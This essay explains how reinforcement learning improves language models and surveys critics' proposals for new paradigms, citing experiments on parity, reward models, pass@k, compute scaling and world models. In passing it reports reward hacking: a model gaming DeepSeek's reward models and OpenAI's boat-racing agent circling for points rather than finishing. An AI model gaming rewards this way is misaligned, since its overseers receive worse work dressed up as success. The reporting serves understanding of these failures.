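A base model and its RL-trained version are the same network with slightly different weights, so it isn't obvious why RL should help so much more than further training on prediction. Tsilivis and colleagues studied this with a task simple enough to follow step by step. They trained small transformers to output the product of a string of 50 numbers, each either +1 or −1. The product is −1 if the string contains an odd number of −1s and +1 otherwise, a property known as *parity*.

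In the main experiment, three quarters of the training examples gave only the string and the answer. The other quarter also showed the working, which was the running product after each number. For the string +1, −1, −1, the working is +1, −1, +1, and the answer is the last value, +1.

Learning to give the answer in one step is very hard. Changing any of the 50 numbers changes the answer, so a model that uses only 49 of them does no better than chance. Researchers believe the number of examples a neural network needs to learn to answer this way grows exponentially with the length of the string. The step-by-step working is much easier to learn, because each step depends only on the previous product and one new number.

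After almost 13 million examples, the models had learned only the easy part of the task, which was to get the answer right when they showed their working. They showed it a quarter of the time, the same proportion as in the training data. The rest of the time they guessed, with a 50% chance of being right, so their overall accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. When the researchers made the models always choose the most probable token, the models stopped showing any working and accuracy fell to 50%.

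The researchers found that this happens whenever fewer than about a third of the examples include working. A short calculation explains why. The working always begins by repeating the first number in the string. A model that has just output this number may have started the working, or it may have guessed an answer that happens to be the same. If a share p of the examples include working, the first possibility has probability p and the second has probability (1 − p)/2. The model continues only if it is more likely to be in the middle of the working:

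p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3

The string determines the answer, so a perfect predictor of this data would always get it right, whether or not it wrote out its working. These models had too few examples to learn to do this. They were large enough, since even a shallow transformer can compute parity, and prediction alone eventually succeeded when the strings had only 11 or 12 numbers.

The researchers then switched to RL, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy reached 100% within a few rounds, and the models began to show their working every time. In the simplest method they tried, the model trains only on its own correct answers. Of 100 attempts, the 25 that show working are all correct, as are about half of the 75 guesses. Attempts with working therefore make up 40% of the new training data, already above the one-third threshold. Each further round doubles the odds of showing the working,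 so the share rises to 57% and then 73%.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model. If p is the share of worked examples in the training data, the number of RL rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, so RL works quickly even when worked examples are quite rare. But the model must learn the working before RL starts. When the researchers started RL too early, the answers sometimes got longer without becoming correct.

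RL made these models rely on a method for computing parity that they had already learned but seldom used. Someone who understood the problem could have done the same by deleting the short examples from the data, but with RL nobody has to know in advance which of a model's habits is useful, as long as someone can check the answers. The team saw the same pattern when small models learned multiplication and when it trained Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on a mixture of short and long solutions to mathematics problems.

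### When checking is easier than producing

Unlike the parity task, which has a perfect checker, RLHF has only a reward model trained on human comparisons. Those comparisons could train the language model directly, so it is odd that training a reward model first works better. The paper *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that the extra step can't add information about what people want, and proves that under idealised conditions both routes lead to the same model.

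In practice, they don't. The researchers trained language models to summarise posts and used GPT-4o to judge how often their summaries beat human-written ones. They trained some models directly on human comparisons. For others, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, then had the language model write 25 new summaries of each post and trained it on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. They used the same loss function and number of training steps for both.

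| Training | Wins with 1.4 billion parameters | Wins with 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example summaries only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Then direct training on human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Or then training on its own summaries, ranked by a reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |

Training the smaller model directly for twice as long brought it only to 52.2%, so more training alone did not explain the difference.

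The paper's preferred explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Prime factors, for example, are easy to check by multiplying but hard to find. Similarly, a few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn what a good summary looks like but not enough to learn how to write one. Once the reward model has learned to recognise good summaries, the developer can train the language model against it as much as they like. In effect, training then searches only among ways of writing that a fairly simple reward model would score highly, which requires less human data.

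The researchers say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they tested. If it is right, RL should help most where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, and DeepSeek's experience fits this. The company left mathematical proofs out of its RL training because they are hard to check automatically, and it found no dependable reward for writing either. It used reward models to judge general helpfulness only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with longer training the model tended to find ways to score well without giving better answers.

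### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

The parity models could already do what RL trained them to do. If the same is true of large language models, RL can make a model more dependable but can't take it beyond what the base model can do. Researchers test this with a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems a model gets right at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or over 99%. After RL, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50%. The model is now far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

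Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models from the Qwen and Llama families with RL-trained versions of the same models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They repeatedly found that the RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. During another training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

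With so many attempts, a model might get some answers right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it solved less than 5% of the time. In five of the six cases they could judge, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing.

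They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the RL-trained model's answers. On the only two problems they checked, these looked like answers the base model already tended to give. By contrast, training a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, a method called *distillation*, raised its pass@k at every k. This evidence suggests that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while RL mostly makes it better at choosing among those it already has.

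*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reported that RL on base models brought a genuine improvement and was "not merely reranking". A month later, Yue and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, partly by giving models from the same project hundreds of attempts at each problem.

They also suggested that longer RL might change the result, and NVIDIA researchers soon tried it in a project called ProRL. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original could not, however many attempts it had. The number of solvable problems grew most in areas where the original model was weak, and grew little or even shrank in some areas where it was already strong, including parts of mathematics. So RL can extend what a model can do, but the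 runs that Yue and colleagues examined may have been too short, and their problems too familiar, to show it. However, ProRL's starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was not a pure predictor.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents another way to extend the range of problems a model can solve. The researchers use repeated attempts to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and RL makes the new reasoning reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from three families. But the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the result is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

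The question itself also has a problem. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a sense the base model can already produce any answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue for counting only what it can produce within a practical number of attempts. By that standard, RL can create abilities just by making old ones more reliable. Suppose a base model gets each step of a problem right half the time. It will complete a twenty-step problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If RL raises its accuracy to 95% per step, the model will succeed 36% of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step.

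The model could then earn rewards on twenty-step problems and move on to longer ones, as the believer in Patel's dialogue expects. A short training run on problems the base model could already solve in a few hundred attempts is not a good test of whether this would happen.

### How much compute RL needs

Even if RL can keep adding abilities, it may become too expensive. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated in October 2025 that RL compute would have to increase about a million times to improve a model as much as moving from one GPT generation to the next. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before.

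Ord began with two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. In one, using 100 times as much inference-time compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart for o3, the next model in the series, fitted this fairly well, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

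So RL seemed to need twice as many factors of ten as inference did for the same gain. Ord combined this with earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference:

100 × pretraining ≈ 10³ × inference ≈ 10⁶ × RL

Ord thinks scaling RL nevertheless looked efficient at first because companies started with so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, then ten times as much RL raises total compute by only about 9%. But xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had spent about as much compute on RL as on pretraining. From that level, ten times as much RL requires 5.5 times the total compute, and a million times as much is infeasible. Ord expected perhaps one more improvement beyond GPT-5 that would take relatively little extra compute.

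He also argued that most of the benefit of RL had come from letting models reason for longer, about 30 times longer in one comparison. This longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

Ord called his million-fold figure an educated guess, and small changes to the assumptions make a large difference. If RL needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as inference instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 30,000-fold. That ratio comes mainly from charts of one kind of mathematics test. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and xAI's chart had no numbers either. The estimate also assumes that developers keep using the same kind of RL.

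Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how much the kind of RL matters. They spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on experiments and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, C is the RL compute, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a halfway point of 1,000 hours and B = 1. It reaches 40% after 1,000 hours, 56% after 10,000 and almost 60% after 100,000. Another tenfold increase would add less than half a percentage point, but switching to a method with a ceiling of 80% could still bring a large improvement.

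Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices raised the performance a model could eventually reach, while others mostly changed how fast it got there. They combined the best choices into one recipe and used the early part of a run to accurately predict its performance at up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Developers can therefore compare methods in short runs before paying for a long one, much as they do with scaling laws for pretraining.

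If RL has a ceiling, extending Ord's straight lines is too optimistic for any one method, since no amount of compute would take it past that point. But a better method can raise the ceiling, and his estimate doesn't account for that. The curves in these results describe performance on problems much like those in training, so they don't establish how much RL improves a model in general.

Pretraining also affects how much compute and data RL needs. Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes with RL on mathematics problems and found that larger models learned more from the same compute and data, although this advantage began to level off. If that holds more widely, spending on a better predictor also reduces the compute and data needed for later RL, and a company would do best to keep funding both.

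There is some broader evidence that the combination worked. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Epoch notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on RL, but it doesn't claim to have shown that they caused it. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, five months after the estimated change, though the date of a change in trend is always uncertain. Reasoning models also use far more compute per answer, and companies improved their data and pretraining over the same period. The index is therefore much stronger evidence for scaling with current methods as a whole than for RL in particular.

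### Using RL to predict text

Most RL so far has needed problems with checkable answers, which are far scarcer than pages of ordinary text. But ordinary text can also provide checkable answers, because a model's prediction can be compared with the text that follows. As described earlier, Li and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning its way to the next sentence. Other researchers have done the same with single tokens.

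In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong and colleagues at Microsoft had a model reason before it predicted the next token of a mathematical text, and rewarded it if the prediction was right. After this training, a model with 14 billion parameters predicted tokens about as accurately as one with 32 billion. The smaller model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so the result does not show that the method could replace ordinary pretraining. Dong and colleagues also left out the tokens that were easy to predict, and using the method on every token would take a lot of computation. With eight attempts at each prediction and 500 tokens per attempt, a model would have to write two million tokens to learn from a 500-token passage.

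A method from NVIDIA called RLP (2025) gives a more informative reward, equal to the amount by which the reasoning reduced the model's loss on the next token:

reward = ln p(next token | text, reasoning) − ln p(next token | text)

Reasoning that raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 90% gets a reward of ln 90, or 4.5 nats. If the next word is already obvious, the reward is almost zero. If reasoning leads the model away from the right word, the reward is negative. RLP needs no separate checker, so in principle it can use any text. NVIDIA reported that RLP raised a 12-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 42.8% to 61.3%.

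Like the method of Li and colleagues, RLP counts as RL, but it has the same goal as pretraining. A perfect predictor could not earn a positive reward on average, because its probabilities would already reflect everything anyone could work out from the text. An ordinary model predicts each token with a fixed amount of computation, and some of its excess loss comes from problems it could solve by reasoning for longer. RLP trains the model to do that extra reasoning, and nobody has to write it out for the model first.

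## The case that something new is needed

Companies now apply reinforcement learning to networks that have already learned to predict human text. Some prominent researchers think this combination won't produce generally useful AI however large it gets, but they disagree about why. Yann LeCun objects to what the network predicts, while Richard Sutton and David Silver object to its dependence on human text. Gary Marcus thinks the network lacks explicit rules, and Ilya Sutskever thinks it learns far too little from each example.

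### LeCun: predict the gist, then plan

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and now has a startup, AMI Labs. He argues that small errors accumulate as a language model writes, and he also objects to training a network to predict raw data at all. A network that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict where every leaf will be on a windy day. Much of that movement is inherently unpredictable, and most of the rest is detail that a driver would ignore.

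His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a news article on the rivals to language models, JEPA compresses its input into an abstract summary and makes its predictions about the summary. One network, the encoder E, turns each scene into a list of numbers. Another, P, predicts the list for the next scene. With x for the scene so far, y for what follows and a for the action taken in between, the two kinds of loss are:

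Token prediction: −ln q(y | x)

JEPA with actions: ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The second formula measures the distance between the predicted list and the real one. Training adjusts the encoder too, so it can learn to keep the car and discard the leaves. But it could also learn to discard everything and give the same numbers for every scene. The predictions would then be perfectly accurate but useless, so training needs an extra safeguard against this.

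A system with such a predictor can plan. It encodes a picture of the goal, uses the predictor to forecast the results of different actions, and carries out the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Suppose the encoding is just a cup's position on a table, the cup is at 2, and the goal is 5. If the predictor forecasts that a short push will move the cup to 3 and a long push will move it to 5, the system chooses the long push. A perfect predictor of text lacks this planning step.

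Meta has shown that this can work on a small scale. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a version of the model, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. This kind of planning is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

LeCun's objection is stronger for video than for text, because writers have already left out most useless detail, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree. But text still contains some, such as the punctuation in product listings, and a language model uses some of its capacity to predict it. Like the case for adding RL, LeCun's objection is about efficiency, not about what a perfect predictor could do.

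### Sutton and Silver: learn from experience

Sutton, a founder of modern RL, is known for the "Bitter Lesson", his observation that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat methods that build in human knowledge. People often cite it in favour of scaling language models, but these models learn from human text, which is also a store of human knowledge. A learner might do better without it.

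In the 1980s, Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out the mathematics of *temporal difference learning*, which lets a system learn without examples of good behaviour. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it can expect from each state s. When it receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it updates the old estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here α sets the size of the update and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, then at 30% after the next moves. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 57%. It can make this update before the game ends and without data on what a human would have played.

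Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led RL research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026. His AlphaZero (2017) beat Stockfish, then a leading chess program. It used a single algorithm to master several board games without learning from human games. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to reach superintelligence the same way.

AlphaZero is the most impressive result the critics can cite, but board games suit its method unusually well. The program can play any number of games, the rules never change, and every game has a clear result. Its opponent is a copy of itself, so the difficulty rises as it improves. Most real-world work has none of these advantages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned nothing from a problem when all 16 of its attempts failed. A network that had never seen human text would fail that way on almost every problem, because it would produce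 random characters, which hardly ever form a proof.

Specifying the right reward is also hard. OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that models trained on human writing pick up roughly normal human values. A system that learns only from its own experience would need another source for those values.

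### Marcus: add symbolic structure

Marcus expects the first AGI to combine deep learning with something else, and has long argued that the missing part is symbolic structure, meaning explicit rules that apply to any input. "If x is y's mother, then y is x's child" works for any two names, including ones nobody has used before. Similarly, a one-line program computes parity for a string of any length, but the small transformers described earlier were still at chance after training on millions of examples unless they wrote out intermediate steps.

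In the 1970s, when symbolic AI dominated the field, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote down the answers as hundreds of if–then rules. The resulting program could use only what the doctors could put into words. "Neurosymbolic" systems are meant to avoid this limit by using a neural network for language and perception and a symbolic program for the rules.

Symbolic programs have a strong record in narrow areas. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, notes that logical solvers already verify computer chips and software, with guarantees that language models cannot offer.

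The evidence for general neurosymbolic systems is much weaker. Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million in March 2026, says its platform designed a strong, flexible, light sheet based on the layered structure of a butterfly's wing. A reporter and an editor at Transformer separately gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so neither system had to invent the idea.

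A language model that writes a program and runs it is already a kind of hybrid. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested how well five recent language models do the writing step, using formal models of games and of open-ended situations. Nearly all the game models ran, but only 28 of 134 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. Most of the errors were additions rather than omissions. The study suggests that many of the games have several reasonable formal descriptions, so a mismatch isn't always a sign of misunderstanding. On the open-ended situations, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced a valid model in all 27 cases, while the other three did so in only 16 or 17.

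So stronger language models seem better at producing symbolic structure when asked. If this continues, Marcus could be right that general AI needs symbols but wrong that it needs a new kind of system.

### Sutskever: models generalise worse than people

Sutskever argued in 2023 that next-token prediction was powerful, but already doubted that it would be the final form of general AI. By November 2025 he had left OpenAI and was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out".

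Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests and yet had so little economic effect. For example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when the user points this out, it apologises and brings back the first. He suspects that companies, perhaps without meaning to, choose RL tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect this second student to have the better career.

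Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, with nobody scoring each manoeuvre. Evolution might explain this, because our ancestors needed to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, but it cannot have prepared people specifically for mathematics and programming, which they also learn from few examples. He concludes that people have a better way of learning.

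This inference is plausible but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as a sense of space and quantity. Marblestone suggests that people may just be better at learning what matters in the human world, which would not make them better at predicting how proteins fold, for example. Still, AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and it still makes mistakes that a person wouldn't.

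Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing principle, but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them in detail. He does expect *value functions* to help. These are estimates, like the chess program's 60%, of how well a task is going before it ends. If a model with a value function gave up on an approach after a thousand steps, it could learn from that immediately. But he thinks this would only make RL faster, since a model could learn the same things more slowly without a value function.

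He divides recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thinks the field must return to research, "just with big computers". He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. SSI has raised $3 billion to try to build one and has published no results that would let outsiders judge its approach.

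### Do predictors lack world models?

Several of these critics suspect that a network trained to predict sequences never learns how the world behind them works. Researchers have tested this in small worlds whose rules they know exactly.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal play. In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. Each move was one of 60 tokens. The training data included no board or rules, and the tokens did not encode which squares were next to each other.

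After training, the model's preferred move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization could not explain this, because the model still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time when it was retrained without games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, and then tested on a set that included those games.

The researchers then trained a much smaller network, called a *probe*, to read the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe misread about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. They then altered the activity so that the probe would report one disc as a different colour, and checked whether the model's predictions changed to match. On average, the new predictions contained 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed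 the same. This worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game. So Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that an even simpler probe could read the board from the same model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

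Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that tests of this kind can be too easy. They prove that a model that always identifies exactly which tokens may come next has fully recovered the rules of its world. But a model can come very close to this without having learned anything. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

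For a harder test, they turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into directions such as "east, north, north", using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some transformers on the shortest route for each journey, some on the shortest routes after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and some on random walks. All the transformers nearly always predicted a legal turn, and those trained on the true shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

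The researchers then checked whether a model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, as a person with a map would. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones.

| Training routes | Same place, same continuations (1 is perfect) | Valid journeys, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
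| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The team drew the map that best fitted the random-walk model's directions, and it contained impossible streets, some of which passed over others. Directions from the real map, with random errors added at the same rate, produced a much more accurate drawing, so random errors alone don't explain the model's mistakes.

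The last row of the table suggests a narrower conclusion than the one these results are often said to prove, that predictors don't learn world models. The first model was trained on shortest routes, which never include a wrong turn, so its data contained no examples of recovering from one. Even a perfect predictor of that data could do anything after a wrong turn. The random walks covered far more of the city, and the model trained on them handled detours almost perfectly until more than half of its turns were replaced, even though its map was strange. It also had about 30 times as many routes to learn from as the first model. Similarly, Othello models trained on random games recovered much more of the game's structure than those trained on championship games.

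In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts planets' orbits discovers gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. The formula that best fitted its force predictions made no physical sense, and five different samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. A comparison system that received the planets' true masses, speeds and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

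Like Kepler, the model could predict orbits without learning about force. Learning about force would have done little to improve its predictions, because the simulation left out the pull of planets on each other, and a light planet's mass barely affects its own path. As in the Wikipedia example in leogao's post, a shallow model could fit the training data about as well as a deep one. The failure still matters to anyone who hopes to extract new science from a predictor, because that requires the deep model.

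The most demanding test so far comes from Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 transformers on chess games and then had an opponent try to trick each one into an illegal move, using only legal moves itself. Every model failed. For models trained by ordinary next-token prediction on random games, the share of games in which an illegal move appeared was:

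| Opponent's strategy | 500,000 training games | 10 million training games |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the moves the model finds most likely | 42% | 17% |
| Plays at random | 95% | 67% |
| Looks for the move most likely to cause an error | 99.6% | 97% |

More training data helped a lot in games whose moves were close to the model's own predictions, but hardly at all against an adversarial opponent. Balogh and Jelasity also tried moves chosen to make a probe decode the board incorrectly. These moves led the model trained on 10 million games to make an illegal move in 54% of games, fewer than random moves did. This suggests that the model was not using the board state that the probe could decode. In most of their models, they found no causal role for such board states, unlike in Othello-GPT.

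All of these models are tiny by current standards, and most learned from a single kind of sequence. Results with large language models are mixed. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle but usually gave inconsistent answers when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models could keep track of a simulated environment over many steps after further training on how actions change it, though the gains depended on how much of the environment the training covered. That further training can still be a form of prediction, so a weak world model alone is not a reason to abandon prediction.

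### How opinion is divided

AAAI surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report, about 20% of them students. Two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. In the best-known result, 76% thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, but accounts of the question differ. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* says it was about "scaling current approaches", which would include RL. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* says it was about adding computing power and data to current models, which is closer to scale alone.

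The figure may also rest on fewer than 475 answers, because respondents could choose their topics. Only slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 61.8% of them thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. This is considerable support for Marcus's view, but many people in the field have spent their careers on symbolic methods.

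According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel of 24 researchers behind the report listed long-term planning, continual learning, memory of specific events and an understanding of causes among the things that were missing. The report came out in March 2025, only about six months after the first reasoning model, so it is weak evidence of what the same people would say now.

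People who run AI companies tend to be more optimistic, and they have more to gain from optimism. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in a 2026 podcast that existing techniques might reach AGI with some further innovation. He gave a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

### Would a missing idea take long to find?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common argument that because language models can't become AGI, AGI must be far away. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a new paradigm is needed, and asks how long it might take to arrive.

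His estimate uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so he expects an equally important idea in about nine more years. Modern deep learning dates from around 2010, so he expects an idea as important as that in about sixteen. He gives a 25% chance that the first idea will arrive within three years, and the same chance that the second will arrive within five.

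We can get the same numbers by assuming that the present is equally likely to be at any point in the gap between two breakthroughs. If a years have passed since the last one, then:

P(next breakthrough within t years) = t / (a + t)

With a = 9, the chance is 25% (3/12) after three years and 50% (9/18) after nine. The formula also gives the other end of the range, which Alexander leaves out, and we can apply it to other dates on his list of landmarks.

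| Size of the missing idea | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning at inference time (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

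The answer depends almost entirely on how big the missing idea is, and the critics disagree about its size. Alexander picks the middle rows because LeCun would keep deep learning and most critics think the field went wrong with language models. His choice seems reasonable, but the calculation can't support it.

The rule's record on Alexander's own dates is mixed. Someone using it in 1976, nine years after 1967, would have expected the next breakthrough around 1985, but it came in about 2010. Someone using it in 2013 would have expected one in 2016, a year before the transformer arrived.

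The next advance as important as the transformer may also fail to fix whatever keeps language models from becoming AGI. Lindy's Law only helps estimate when such an advance will appear. If AGI needs two new ideas, as Hassabis thinks possible, and each independently has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both by then is about 6%.

Alexander thinks the rule, if anything, overestimates the wait, because although later ideas may be harder to find, the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI systems are starting to help them. He may be right, but this is a separate forecast, and it does not make the rule an upper bound on the wait, as he suggests it does. His main point holds either way. A 25% chance within three to five years is too high to justify ignoring the risks of AGI, even for someone who is sure that language models are a dead end. Sutskever's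 range of 5 to 20 years is compatible with this.

### From a new idea to a working system

The argument also depends on companies being able to use a new idea quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says that most of that time was spent scaling up, and that the computers now exist. Sutskever adds that researchers can test ideas with little computing power. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom, ran on two graphics processors, and the experiments in the original transformer paper used at most 64.

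The alternatives that already exist suggest a slower transition, because the data used for language models may not carry over, even though the computers can. World models need video of people doing ordinary things, ideally from their own point of view, and there is much less of that than text. Startups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey raised $310 million to build world models, calls current world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Google's Genie 3 generates realistic interactive scenes from text, but they last only a few minutes, and an agent inside them can do little more than walk and jump.

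LeCun's AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion and has no plans yet to earn revenue. Silver's company has no product. None of the alternatives has produced a system that rivals language models across a broad range of tasks, though all have received far less investment.

Alexander's last argument is that a new paradigm would probably start from wherever language models stop improving. Companies have little reason to take risks while scaling still works, and if it stalls, they will try the proposals they already have. RL with verifiable rewards is a precedent, since it arrived as the gains from larger pretraining runs were becoming expensive, and it built on pretrained models. A neurosymbolic system or a better value function could be added to existing models in the same way. But Silver wants to discard what models have learned from people, so his approach would have to start from scratch and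 catch up.

Language models might also find the missing idea themselves. Marblestone points out that scaling could solve a problem like continual learning indirectly, by producing an AI researcher that can solve it. He doubts this will happen soon because he thinks language models will struggle to think outside the paradigm that produced them. Others in the field, though, are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two.

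## Whether a predictor with fixed weights can learn on the job

Language models lack continual learning, so a model can learn on the job only from its input. In theory, this need not matter, because a perfect predictor of people's progress would have to make the same progress itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that this holds only for an ideal predictor and that real language models can't make that progress. The people who replied disagreed about whether he was right and whether ordinary jobs need this kind of learning.

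### What a frozen model would have to imitate

Byrnes's examples of real learners are AlphaZero, the human brain and the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games from the score. Each has a way of choosing its next action and a way of permanently changing itself afterwards. Each can go from almost no knowledge to expert skill, because new knowledge builds on old, and each can discover things nobody showed it.

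He thinks people who discuss language models too often treat continual learning as a memory problem that longer inputs or better notes would solve. But no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert. The expert has spent twenty years collecting facts about her field and changing how she thinks about it.

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Record a deep Q network as it learns the game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million steps of practice.
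2. Train a transformer to predict the network's next move, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.
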